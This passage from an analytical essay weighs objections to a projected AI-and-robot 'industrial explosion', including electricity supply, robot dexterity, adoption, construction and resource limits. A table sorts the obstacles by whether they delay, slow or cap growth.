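The project's answer is therefore strongest for electricity, where Binder's figures suggest a slower start than Plan A describes but very fast growth later. Its answer on robots depends mainly on the belief that sufficiently intelligent AI will master physical work. Lee doubts this, and found Plan A so implausible that he struggled to respond. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence could do almost anything and people like himself.

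### Delays, slower growth and ceilings

Some of the objections imply that growth would start later, some that each doubling would take longer, and others that growth would stop at a certain level.

| Obstacle | Main effect | Rough size, where there is an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that lack dexterity or practical knowledge | Delays the start | Cotra expects full self-sufficiency within 10 years; Lee's median is 50 |
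| Slow adoption by firms and regulators | Delays the start | A few years for Binder; decades for Narayanan |
| A collapse in AI investment | Delays the start | Until investors return |
| Slow construction | Slows growth | A doubling time of about 17 months with an average lag of two years for buildings |
| Shortages of electricity, chips or gears | Slows the first doublings | About four years for electricity to double the first time |
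| High consumption | Slows growth | Twice the doubling time if people consume half of output |
| Tasks that only people can do | Caps growth until robots learn them | About 20-fold if one task in 20 remains |
| A natural resource that nothing can replace | Caps growth | Depends on the resource |

Some kinds of obstacle can have different effects depending on the details. A law against robots in factories would delay the start of expansion until the government repealed it, but a permit that took two years to get for every new plant would slow each round of expansion. Robots that needed frequent repairs would slow growth, but robots that wore out before building their replacements would prevent an industrial explosion.

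A high ceiling on output would hardly affect the early years of growth. If output doubled every year, it would take more than four years to rise 20-fold, which is longer than the build-up in *AI 2027*. A shortage of gears or power plants would matter much more in those early years, even if industry could eventually make enough of both. Delays affect the military balance mainly if some countries are delayed more than others.
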